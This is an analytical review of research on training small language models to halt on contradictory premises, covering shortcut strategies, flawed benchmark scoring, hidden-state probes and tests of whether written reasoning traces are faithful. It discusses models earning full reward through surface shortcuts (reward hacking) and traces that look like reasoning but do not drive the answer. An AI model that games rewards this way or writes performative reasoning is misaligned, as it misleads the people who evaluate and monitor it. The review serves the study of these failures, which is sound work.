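The small models that Liu and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO scored 1.000 on unanswerable price problems by answering "Unknown" to everything. Always answering False would similarly work on the contradictory problems in Conflict-Aware Fusion, where every query requires that answer, but it would fail on the base problems, some of which have True answers. The finished halting models scored 1.000 on both kinds of problem, so they must respond to some difference between them. That difference could be the contradiction or something easier to spot.

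### Shortcuts that would earn a perfect score

A program makes each base problem contradictory by filling in a template and adding the resulting sentence to the facts. Bao and colleagues describe one template and print one example of its output, "Anne is not cold or not nice". The template takes the problem's facts and rules as input, so the properties probably vary between problems, but nothing in the paper suggests that the form of the sentence varies.

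A model could therefore learn to answer False whenever the facts contain "not … or not …" and to deduce as usual otherwise. It would have to distinguish facts from rules, since rewritten rules also contain negations, but the facts come first in the input. Counting the facts without processing their content would be a cruder shortcut, but it would work just as well. The benchmark's other alterations delete or rewrite rules and leave the facts unchanged, whereas the contradictory version of Anne's problem has two facts instead of one.

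Bao and colleagues argue that their reinforcement learning leaves "no reward hacking surface" because an exact program computes the reward. But a model earns the full reward for any strategy that matches the program's labels on the training problems, and both shortcuts would match them. More test problems from the same template wouldn't expose the shortcuts. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark is synthetic and that a perfect score doesn't mean a model can handle contradictions in general.

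### What the zeros of the untreated models measure

The main evidence for logic inertia is that the models trained without the pipeline scored 0.000 on contradictory problems. In *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, Bao and Fu (2025) report that they trained these models (BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama) on only the 80 base problems, one question at a time, with True or False as the label. None of those problems contained a contradiction, so the models had no chance to learn that a contradiction makes every answer False.

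In Anne's base problem, all four answers are True. The added fact changes all four labels to False, so a model that repeats its original answers gets every one wrong. A classical logician who answered True would also score zero, because contradictory premises entail every statement, including that Anne is nice. The score doesn't distinguish a model that missed the contradiction from one that detected it but had learned no special response to it.

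The models may not have been deducing their answers. If every base problem has four True answers, as Anne's does, a model that has learned only to answer True would score 1.00 on the base problems, on those missing a redundant rule and on the equivalent rewrites. It would score 0.00 on contradictions. If the missing essential rule is the one from cold to rough, only "Anne is cold" remains True, and the model would score 0.25. Bao and Fu report exactly these scores for all three models. A model that ignored the rules would therefore also get the perfect scores on rewrites that they take as evidence that the models capture logical equivalence. The later paper gives slightly different scores for what looks like the same experiment, including 0.645 for Qwen2 on stacked rewrites. A model that always answered True couldn't have produced that score, so at least in that run Qwen2 was responding to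 the wording.

Other parts of the later paper suggest that many base answers are False. Bao and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to check a sample of the benchmark's labels, listing each query's label before applying the halting convention. Of 42 queries from contradictory problems, 12 were True and 30 were already False. A model that deduced perfectly but never noticed a contradiction would answer 71% of these queries correctly.

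GPT-4o scored 56.0%, counted by question, which is below the 71% that a perfect reasoner would score if it ignored contradictions. Fusion-LRA, the model with only fine-tuning on the written check, scored 0.705, close to that 71%, and its 0.988 on base problems shows that it deduced almost perfectly. The comparison only works if Fusion-LRA's score also counts questions. Bao and colleagues describe their main measure as exact match over whole problems, but with 20 base problems in the test set, exact match can only give multiples of 0.05. Their base scores include 0.988, 0.525 and 0.263, which are 79, 42 and 21 out of 80. Bao and Fu's base test set had 80 questions, which suggests that these scores count questions.

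The Lean sample is small, and it doesn't fit the untreated models' scores. If most of the answers were already False, a model that deduced correctly and ignored the contradiction would have scored well above 0.000. After the LIRE stage, the 1.5B and 8B models both scored 0.344 on contradictory problems, although their base scores were 0.812 and 0.549. The scores could match because both models ignored the added fact, in which case ignoring it would give a score of about a third. So a model that ignores contradictions might score 0, about a third or about 70%, depending on which results are used. Counting only the queries whose label the contradiction changes would remove the ambiguity, because a model that deduced correctly and ignored the contradiction would get all of them wrong.

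Bao and colleagues don't print the prompts they used for GPT-4o and Gemma-3-4B, so readers can't tell whether the prompts explained the halting convention. Without that explanation, True is a reasonable answer to "Anne is nice". GPT-4o tends to point out a conflict and then continue the deduction, which is clearly a failure only if the prompt included an instruction to stop.

GPT-4o behaved very differently on a test that did give it a way to refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered questions and their supporting passages so that some no longer had a reliable answer, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. They asked each model to either answer or return a code for the kind of defect. On single-document questions, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those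 it could have answered. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different material, but it suggests that GPT-4o's 56.0% is not a fixed property of the model.

### The model that wrote no check

The Mixed-Aug baseline was trained on varied data without a written check, so its answers couldn't depend on one. The paper gives two incompatible scores for it on contradictory problems. The score is 0.972 in the main comparison and in a table of the method's earlier iterations, but an ablation table gives 0.000 for Qwen2 trained on the Mixed-Aug data. The scores on base problems (0.525) and with an essential rule missing (0.405) are the same in all three places, so all three appear to report the same run. Bao and colleagues rely on the 0.972 in their discussion.

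The Lean sample included 61 questions from base problems, of which 32 were False and 29 True. A model that always answered False would score 52% on these, and one that always answered True would score 48%. Mixed-Aug's 0.525 is close to both. It could have been answering False nearly everywhere, which would give it a score near 1.000 on contradictions, or True, which would give it 0.000. The number of True and False answers on each kind of problem would show which happened.

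If 0.972 is right, a small model can give the halting answer without a written check, and the finished models could also have learned to answer False directly from the premises, in which case the verdict might not affect the answer. But even the higher figure would be weak evidence for this, because a model that answers False too often may not have learned to recognise contradictory premises.

If 0.000 is right, the model learned nothing about contradictions from the varied data without a written check. That would support Bao and colleagues' claim that reliability comes from the check and not from more data. But the check might improve reliability through its effect on training. Learning to predict "contradiction" or "consistent" gives the model direct feedback about each set of premises, which could change its hidden states. The answer could then depend on those hidden states and not on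 the written check.

### Transfer to other data

To test whether the method works outside the benchmark, Bao and colleagues put a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, through the full pipeline and tested it on two existing datasets it hadn't trained on. MNLI consists of pairs of sentences from several genres of English, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The task in LogicNLI is similar but uses sets of logical statements.

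| Training | LogicNLI | MNLI, contradictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 58.5% | 34.1% |
| Mixed-Aug | 65.2% | 41.5% |
| Fusion-LRA | 92.4% | 78.3% |
| Full pipeline | 98.2% | 89.4% |

Every MNLI pair in this test is a contradiction, so a model that answered "contradiction" to everything would score 100%. The test doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of consistent pairs that the model reports as contradictory. An 89.4% detection rate would be impressive with a 5% false-alarm rate, but if the false-alarm rate were also 89.4%, the model would be unable to tell contradictory pairs from consistent ones. The pipeline rewards reporting contradictions, and every test response had to begin with a step called "Detect Contradiction", both of which may encourage false alarms. The improvement from 34.1% to 89.4% could come from better detection, a greater tendency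 to report contradictions, or both.

The LogicNLI result may be stronger, because if the 98.2% covers the whole dataset, the model must also have recognised many pairs that weren't contradictory. But the paper's caption refers to "contradiction subsets" after naming both datasets, so the LogicNLI test may also have included only contradictions.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Changing the sentence added to Anne's problem would distinguish a shortcut from a real check. The table shows how a model using either shortcut would answer "Anne is nice", assuming it deduces correctly whenever it doesn't halt.

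| Added fact | Required answer | Model that looks for "not … or not …" | Model that counts facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is not cold or not nice | False | False | False |
| If Anne is nice, she is not cold | False | True | False |
| Anne is not young | False | True | False |
| Anne is not cold or not tall | True | False | False |
| Anne is tall | True | True | False |

The first added fact is the paper's printed example, and it is the only one for which both shortcuts give the required answer. The second fact is logically equivalent to the first but has a different form. The fourth has the same form as the first and differs by one word, but it is harmless because it only implies that Anne isn't tall.

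A model that failed on a new form of contradiction might still be checking premises, because models often change their answers when only the wording changes. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that rewrites a logic problem in an equivalent form and checks whether a model's two answers agree. Across 3,091 groups of problems, six widely used models gave inconsistent answers in 20.84% to 29.44% of cases. The finished 1.5B halting model also had trouble with rewording, scoring 0.773 on problems with two to five stacked rewrites, where the 8B model scored 1.000. Its errors were concentrated on problems with three or more rewrites. A test for premise checking should therefore compare reworded contradictions with reworded consistent problems. A much larger drop in accuracy on the contradictions would suggest a shortcut specific to halting.

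Muhamed and colleagues offer a useful template for harmless facts. Their 176 ways of altering a question come in three levels of intensity, and at the lowest level the defect is slight enough that a competent model should still answer. They altered only questions that the leading models in their study had already answered correctly, so a refusal at the lowest level is more likely a reaction to the alteration than a sign that the question was too hard.

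The number of steps needed to find a contradiction can vary while the form of the contradicting sentence stays the same. "Anne is not cold" conflicts with a conclusion that takes one step to reach, "Anne is not rough" with one that takes two, "Anne is not young" three and "Anne is not nice" four. A model that has to derive the conflict will probably make more mistakes as the number of steps grows, whereas a model that reacts to the word "not" should do equally well at every depth. The second model would also halt at "Anne is not tall", which contradicts nothing, so the test needs harmless facts like this one alongside the deep contradictions.

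Passing all these tests would show that a model responds to contradictions however they are worded, but the model could still do so without using its written verdict.

### Tests on models that never learned to halt

Two independent benchmarks include contradictions that take several deductions to find. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models a fictional map as a list of displacements from each object to the next, such as "five units east and two north". For *n* objects, *n* − 1 such relations are enough to fix every position. In the contradictory version, the researchers gave *n* relations that couldn't all be true. They asked the model to work out the relation between two objects, and the prompt told it to write "INCONSISTENT" if it found contradictory information.

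The test had 380 questions. The researchers' maps have 20 objects, which form 380 ordered pairs, so the questions may all concern one contradictory map. The middle column shows how often the models got east and west wrong on a consistent map described in the same way.

| Model | Errors on the consistent map | Contradictions reported |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.00% | 98.95% |
| o1-mini | 6.32% | 91.32% |
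| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.70% | 58.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.14% | 41.32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 79.79% | 31.05% |
| Qwen2-7B | 73.60% | 21.84% |
| GPT-4o | 72.73% | 15.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.19% | 9.47% |

The models that could add up the displacements usually found the contradiction, and the others usually missed it. GPT-4o's score of 15.00% therefore may not be due to logic inertia, because a model that can't follow the chain can't discover that it leads to a conflict. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often the models wrote "INCONSISTENT" about consistent maps, although a model that always wrote it would have scored 100%.

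Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, avoided the first of these problems by using deductions that most models find easy. They tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of rules of the form "if X₀ then X₁", with random tokens as names. They first varied the length of the chain, then added irrelevant rules to a short one. In the contradiction test, the chain had five steps, and an extra premise denied the conclusion of the second step, for instance "X₂ is false". The question was about X₅, so a model couldn't find the conflict by matching the question against the extra premise and had to make two deductions. Models could answer True, False or Indeterminate, and the benchmark counted Indeterminate as correct when the premises were contradictory.

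All seven instruction-tuned models, which had a limit of 128 output tokens, followed chains of 128 steps without a single error. On contradictions, six of them scored 0.000 and the seventh, with 24 billion parameters, got one problem right out of 320. Nine reasoning models, which could write thousands of tokens before answering, did better:

| Reasoning model | Score on contradictions | 95% interval |
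|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.725 | 0.57–0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.725 | 0.57–0.84 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (small-model run) | 0.714 | 0.36–0.92 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.675 | 0.52–0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.625 | 0.47–0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.525 | 0.38–0.67 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (larger-model run) | 0.475 | 0.33–0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.425 | 0.29–0.58 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.075 | 0.03–0.20 |

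Most of these scores come from only 40 problems, and the small-model run of Phi-4-reasoning-plus from seven, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between the two groups is much clearer. It suggests that writing out reasoning helps a model respond to contradictions, but the groups also differ in their training, so the written text may not be the cause.

The order of the premises also affected the scores, although order doesn't change whether premises contradict each other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.900 when the extra premise came after the chain and 0.550 when it came first. Three other small models showed the same pattern, while two of the larger ones did better when the contradiction came first.

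Islam and colleagues didn't tell the models to answer Indeterminate when premises conflict, and they point out that the models' scores may partly reflect how each one understood the instructions. They also recognise that the labels aren't balanced. The correct answer is True throughout the first two tests and Indeterminate throughout the third, so a model that always answered True would get the same scores as most of the instruction-tuned models on long chains and contradictions. The better reasoning models answered True on consistent chains and often Indeterminate on contradictory ones, so they weren't always giving the same answer, but they could have been reacting to the words "is false", which appear only in the contradictory problems.

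The same problems could test the halting models, with False in place of Indeterminate. The form of the contradiction and the random names would be new to the models, and the consistent chains would reveal some false alarms. The benchmark's irrelevant rules could also be used to build the missing control. If a problem contains "if Y₀ then Y₁" and nothing asserts Y₀, the premise "Y₁ is false" contradicts nothing, so a model that halts on it has reacted to the wording.

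## What the hidden states register before the verdict is written

A halting model that writes no deductions before its verdict must use its hidden states to detect the contradiction. Researchers can look for signs of this detection with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from hidden states. The results below come from models that were not trained to halt on contradictions, but the same method would work on halting models.

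### How a probe works

To build a probe for contradictions, an experimenter runs the model on many problems and saves its hidden state at a chosen token and layer. Each saved vector $h$ gets the label 1 if the premises conflict and 0 if they don't. A linear probe then computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring $p$ close to the labels, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. If the hidden state had only two numbers, $h = (1, 0.5)$, and training had produced $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum would be 1 and the probe would give a probability of about 0.73 that the premises conflict.

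The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could find the contradiction itself, from hidden states that only record the premises. Linear probes are simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task, according to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). But they can still memorise their training labels. Hidden states in models of this size contain more than a thousand numbers, and the benchmark provides only 80 of these vectors for training, one per group, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling, even a random one.

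A probe's score is informative only on new problems. Hidden states from the same trace resemble each other, so the 2026 study split its data by question to avoid testing a probe on a trace it had trained on. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### Answers that become readable during the trace

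Training a separate probe for each token position shows when a piece of information becomes readable. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used this method on small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" to test whether models find the answer while reading the problem or while writing the trace. Examples in the prompt set a fixed format for the trace, in which the models repeated the equations, wrote B = 5, substituted it and wrote A = 6.

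The researchers trained one probe for every combination of token position $t$, layer $\ell$ and variable $v$, and each probe had to name the variable's value, a single digit. The moment at which the value becomes readable is

$$t^*(v) = \min\{t \mid \max_{\ell} \text{acc}(t, \ell, v) > 0.9\}$$

or the first position at which a probe on any layer is more than 90% accurate. Each probe had 10,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems. The two sets shared no arithmetic expressions, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 is 5.

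The table shows the best accuracy that any probe reached before and during the trace, for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Value to read | Calculations needed | Before the trace | During the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, when the problem gives B = 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B, in the example above | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| A, in the example above | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A, in a longer problem | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |
| C, which the answer doesn't depend on | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |

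Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern on problems like the example. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answer as they write, and that the traces are faithful. When they swapped hidden states between problems, changes to the trace affected the answer far more than changes to the question did.

The 90% threshold misses some early work. An accuracy of 50.5% is far better than guessing among ten digits, so the model had often calculated B before it started writing. It had made similar progress on the irrelevant variable C, but C became less readable during the trace. The model therefore seems to have completed only the calculations it went on to write.

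Anne's contradiction takes four deductions to find, so by analogy with the arithmetic problems, a model would be unlikely to have found it before writing anything. But those problems have ten possible answers and no obvious shortcut, whereas a halting model chooses between two verdicts and may be able to recognise a contradiction from the form of one sentence. Kudo and colleagues discuss a study by Kyle Cox in which a probe could predict the answers to some questions, including ones about sports, from the end of the prompt, but struggled on a logical deduction task. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the models could answer the more predictable questions from general knowledge, without a reasoning trace.

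### Answers that become readable before the trace states them

An answer can also form during the trace but well before the model writes it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. For their main measurement, they used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens applies the model's own final conversion to a hidden state from inside the network, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including the correct answer.

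They split each trace into $T$ steps and compared two things after each one. The first was whether the probability of the correct answer, $p_t$, exceeded 0.3, which they took as a sign that the model had committed to it. The second was whether the answer had appeared in the text so far, written as $c_t = 1$ if it had and 0 if not. Their agreement score is the share of steps at which the two match:

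$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[p_t > 0.3] = c_t\,\big]$$

Suppose a trace has ten steps, the probability passes 0.3 at step 2, and the answer appears in the text at step 9. The two measures match at steps 1, 9 and 10, which is three of the ten steps, so the agreement is 0.3.

Agreement averaged 61.9% but varied widely between tasks. Across the nine models, it averaged about 68% on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false rule puzzles resembling Anne's, and 27% on ProsQA, which involves planning a path through a graph. On PrOntoQA alone, it ranged from 49.5% to 91.4% across models. Written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where agreement was lowest, although ProsQA accounts for much of that correlation.

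In 58.0% of the mismatches, the probability of the answer barely changed during the step. Li and colleagues call these steps confabulated because they think the model had already settled on its answer and kept writing plausible reasoning. But their main definition requires only a mismatch and a steady probability, so it would also cover a step where the answer was already in the text but its probability stayed low. The text of these steps seems to have mattered little either way. Replacing it changed accuracy by only 0.002, while replacing other steps hurt accuracy more.

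The two studies measured different things, so these results may not contradict Kudo and colleagues' conclusion, though they appear to. Li and colleagues took their first reading after the first written step, so they can't tell whether a model had its answer before it began to write. An answer that formed at step 2 of a ten-step trace would count as formed during the trace for Kudo and colleagues, but as too early for Li and colleagues. The traces also differ, because each line of the arithmetic traces supplies a number for the next and the answer comes last, whereas a model writing freely can repeat itself or check its work after finding the answer.

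A halting model's trace has a fixed format, like the arithmetic traces, but its answer is True or False, as in PrOntoQA. Neither study establishes what a halting model would do.

### Recognising a flawed question and answering it anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025; a different group from the developers of ANCHOR) studied a situation closer to halting. They tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems from SUM, a dataset that pairs answerable problems with unanswerable versions. Its creators made problems unanswerable by deleting key information, making it ambiguous, adding unrealistic conditions or unrelated objects, or removing the question itself. The prompt instructed the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information or had no solution.

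One problem asks for a calculation with an operation, ⊗, that it never defines. The correct response is to say that the operation is undefined and decline to answer. Some models failed by inventing the missing information and giving a number. Others kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. In one of these traces, the model repeatedly returned to the problem's wording even after suggesting that information might be missing.

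To find out whether the models had noticed the flaw during failed attempts, the researchers paused them partway through and made them give a final answer immediately. They paused traces that ran out of tokens wherever the model had written "wait", and traces with an invented answer at blank lines. The models could then decline correctly in more than half of the traces that had run out of tokens and in a notable share of those with invented answers. When the researchers asked why the question was unanswerable, the models usually gave the right explanation.

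That last request reveals that the question is flawed, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the model had noticed the flaw on its own. A long trace also has many pauses, and at each one the model has another chance to reply "I don't know". Using the same pauses in traces for answerable questions would show how often the models give that reply without good reason.

The probe avoids both problems because it needs no further question and has a fixed decision rule. Liu and colleagues trained it on 2,000 pairs of questions to tell answerable from unanswerable ones. Its input was the attention term in one layer's update to the hidden state. At each point in the trace, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens up to there. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning progressed, and for most models it was above 0.8 by the end. The table compares how well the probe separated the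 questions, using the complete traces, with how often the models actually declined:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Probe's AUROC | Probe's AUROC on a second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 0.908 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 0.925 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 0.936 | 0.970 |

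The probe did almost as well on R1-Distill-Llama-8B as on Qwen3-14B, although Qwen3-14B declined to answer more than three times as often. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise unanswerable questions but lack the confidence to act on it. When the models replied "I don't know" at a pause, they gave the reply a lower probability in failed traces than in successful ones.

The steady rise in accuracy is harder to interpret. An average over more tokens is less noisy, so accuracy could rise even if no single hidden state became more informative. The trace also contains more evidence as it gets longer. Once a model has written that the problem may lack information, a probe can detect those words in the hidden states that follow, but a reader could also find them in the text.

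The probe picked up signs of flawed questions that the models' own interim answers missed. Liu and colleagues built a program that monitors the trace and, when it detects a flawed question, inserts a warning that information may be missing and an instruction to stop if so. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B declined 73.9% of the unanswerable questions when the program used the probe as its detector, and 41.6% when it relied on an interim reply of "I don't know". Across the five models, the probe version raised the share of unanswerable questions declined to between 60.9% and 78.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

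This is good evidence that an outside program can use the signal, but not that the model can, because the program read the probe and told the model about the flaw in words. When the researchers left out the warning and only made R1-Distill-Llama-8B stop early, it declined 26.1% of the questions instead of 60.9%.

### Why a readable signal need not be used

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a probe can detect information in the hidden states even if the model doesn't use it. Later layers may ignore a direction that the probe depends on. Kudo and colleagues found possible examples among the mistakes of Llama-3.2-3B, where the probe had often decoded the correct value of B before the model wrote a wrong one. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) could predict from the hidden states of Qwen3 models whether the models' reasoning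 would succeed. But when they used these predictions to decide when a model should ask for help, the help was as likely to make correct reasoning wrong as to fix incorrect reasoning. They conclude that the model doesn't necessarily use this signal to assess its own work.

The probe may also be detecting something other than the property it is labelled with. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how easily this happens with contradictions. They tested 18 models with up to 9 billion parameters on pairs such as "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". Twelve of the models correctly classified fewer than 1% of the contradictions. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" every time, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions.

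The researchers then trained a probe to separate this model's correct predictions from its mistakes. In the early layers, the probe was wrong less than 1% of the time. But the model was right on nearly all the entailments and wrong on all the contradictions, and each kind of pair had its own sentence templates. A probe that recognised the templates would have done as well without any information about the model's reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos warn that their probe may instead have detected which answer the model was about to give. They also applied the early-layer probe to late layers, where it was wrong about 86% of the time, much worse than guessing. The same direction can therefore indicate nearly opposite things in early and late layers, and a halting model would need a separate probe for each layer.

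Contradictions that depend on logic are harder for probes to detect than those visible in the wording. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes a linear probe for detecting generated text that conflicts with its source. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news articles, but 0.75 on a dataset of mainly logical contradictions.

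One safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier given only the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained nonlinear probes (small neural networks) to predict whether a Qwen3 model's final answer would be correct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4-billion and the 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier given eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided in advance to count only an improvement of at least 0.05 as use of the hidden states, and the probes' improvement was smaller for both models.

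In the same study, how a probe ranked wrong answers depended on how it was trained. Some wrong answers came from traces that had passed a point after which the model almost never recovered, and others from traces that could still have ended correctly. A probe trained on final answers ranked a trace that had passed this point above one that hadn't with probability 0.76. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states did so with probability 0.40. The hidden states can support either ranking, so a probe's output isn't necessarily the model's own assessment.

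Control tasks test how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the model. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, for instance by randomly assigning each name in the benchmark to "conflict" or "no conflict". These labels have nothing to do with logic, so the probe can only memorise them. If it does nearly as well on them as on the real labels, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. The difference between the two scores is therefore more useful than the real-label score alone.

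Random labels don't rule out surface features, since detecting the word "not" can be much easier for a probe than memorising names. Ruling them out requires keeping the wording the same while the correct label changes. *Outcome Is Not Verification*, an anonymous manuscript under review, describes such a test with simple logical rules. The same written step appears in two problems, valid in one and invalid in the other because the facts differ. Among traces with the same final outcome, a probe trained on the validity of each step reached an average AUROC of 0.975 in separating valid from invalid steps, compared with 0.697 for one trained on whether the final answer was correct. The difference matters for halting models because a probe that predicts the coming answer could easily be mistaken for one that detects the contradiction.

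### A probe for Anne's contradiction

A useful probe for a halting model needs pairs of problems that contain the same words and differ only in whether the premises conflict. Take the contradictory version of Anne's problem, with the added fact that she is not cold or not nice, and suppose that it also has the irrelevant rule that tall people are quiet. Swapping the conclusions of two rules removes the contradiction:

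| | Contradictory | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Added fact | Anne is not cold or not nice | Anne is not cold or not nice |
| One rule | Young people are nice | Young people are quiet |
| Another rule | Tall people are quiet | Tall people are nice |
| "Anne is nice" | False | False |
| "Anne is cold" | False | True |

In the consistent version, nothing makes Anne nice, so the added fact creates no contradiction. Counting words or facts can't distinguish the two versions. If both ask whether Anne is nice, the answer is False either way, so a probe that separates them can't be detecting the upcoming answer. The experimenter would train the probe on many such pairs, then test it on other forms of contradiction, such as "Anne is not nice" or "If Anne is nice, she is not cold", each paired with a consistent version. If the probe fails on the new forms, it has probably learned something specific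 to "not … or not …".

The order of the input provides another check, because the facts come before the rules. After the model has read only that Anne is green or blue and that she is not cold or not nice, there is no contradiction to detect. If a probe predicts one at that point on the benchmark's original problems, it must be relying on the form of the sentence. The model could first detect the conflict at the last token of the premises, so the experimenter should read the hidden states there, as well as just before and after the verdict.

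A second probe would look for the answer. It would train on consistent problems only, where some answers are True and others False, and then read the contradictory problems with the query "Anne is cold". A model that ignored the contradiction would lean towards True on this query, so an early leaning towards False would be a sign of halting. For a model that has passed the behavioural controls, the three causal pictures predict:

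| | Conflict readable before the verdict | "False" readable before the verdict | "False" readable after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict causes the halt | Yes | No | Yes |
| The premises cause both separately | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| The model settles on the answer first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first column is the same for all three pictures because a model can't reliably write a correct verdict without some information about the conflict. Finding the conflict in the hidden states would therefore support the claim that the model checks its premises, but wouldn't show that the verdict affects the answer. The middle column is more informative, though not decisive. A model about to write "contradiction" may already represent the "False" that usually follows, even if its answer will depend on the written word. A linear probe could also miss an early leaning toward an answer if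 the model encodes it nonlinearly. Telling the pictures apart requires changing the verdict or the hidden states and checking whether the answer changes.

A probe that detects the conflict after a correct verdict may only be picking up the verdict's words. Fusion-LRA sometimes passed contradictory premises, and those incorrect verdicts are more useful. If the probe detects the conflict just before such a verdict, the model had the information but failed to report it, much as Liu and colleagues describe for unanswerable questions. If the probe finds nothing at that point but works elsewhere, the model probably never detected the conflict, and the verdict is mistaken but may still be faithful. Probing the same traces after the false verdict would show whether the information is still present and available for the answer.

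The same probes could test Bao and colleagues' claim that their training fuses the verification signal into the hidden states. They would be run on both the trained model and the original Qwen2-1.5B, before any of the four training stages. If a probe finds the conflict equally well in both, the training mostly taught the model to act on information already in its hidden states. If it does much better on the trained model, a comparison with Mixed-Aug, which wrote no check, would test whether learning to write the check made the difference.

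## Whether changing the written verdict changes the answer

A halting model's verdict matters to its answer only if a different verdict would have led to a different answer. Bao and colleagues do not report testing this on their models, but the usual tests are simple to adapt. In those tests, Lanham and colleagues edited the traces of an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, far larger than any halting model, and measured whether its answers changed.

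### Four ways to edit a trace

Lanham and colleagues used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces for each question. A typical trace had four sentences. They then used a fixed prompt to get the model's most likely answer, so they could alter the trace and leave everything else unchanged.

To test how early the answer settles, the researchers cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked for the answer at each point. They plotted how often these answers matched the original one and used the area above the curve as a score. The score is zero if the model always gives its final answer without any trace. On algebra problems the score was 0.44, and the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On easy school science questions the score was 0.02, so the reasoning rarely changed the answer.

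Inserting a mistake tests whether the model follows its trace. A second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The scores again ranged widely, from 0.52 on algebra to 0.07 on easy science.

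The other two edits test whether a trace could help for reasons other than its stated content. A model might encode information in its choice of words, so the researchers had another model paraphrase the trace without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed. A model might also benefit simply from having more tokens to compute over, so they replaced the trace with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy on any task.

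On a contradictory problem, where a halting model should answer False, the four edits would have these implications:

| Edit | If the answer is still False | If the answer changes to True |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the answer before the verdict | The model doesn't need a verdict to answer False, but might still follow one | It needs something in the trace, perhaps only more computation |
| Replace "contradiction" with "consistent" | The false verdict didn't determine the answer, or the model corrected it later | The answer depends on the verdict |
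| Reword the verdict | The exact wording doesn't matter, and the verdict may not matter either | The model responds to particular words and not just to their meaning |
| Replace the verdict with dots | The words are unnecessary, but the extra tokens may not be | The words matter, or the dots confuse the model |

Rewording is more useful here than it was for Lanham and colleagues, because the preference training used one fixed template for contradictory problems. A halting model may have learned to answer False after the word "Halt" regardless of what the preceding sentence means. If so, the reworded verdict "these facts can't all be true" might have no effect on the answer, even though a reader would take it to mean the same thing as the template's wording.

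The details of the filler also matter. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single set of three dots, citing evidence that non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements. It then scores a trace as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer changes} \\ 0 & \text{if it stays the same} \end{cases}$$

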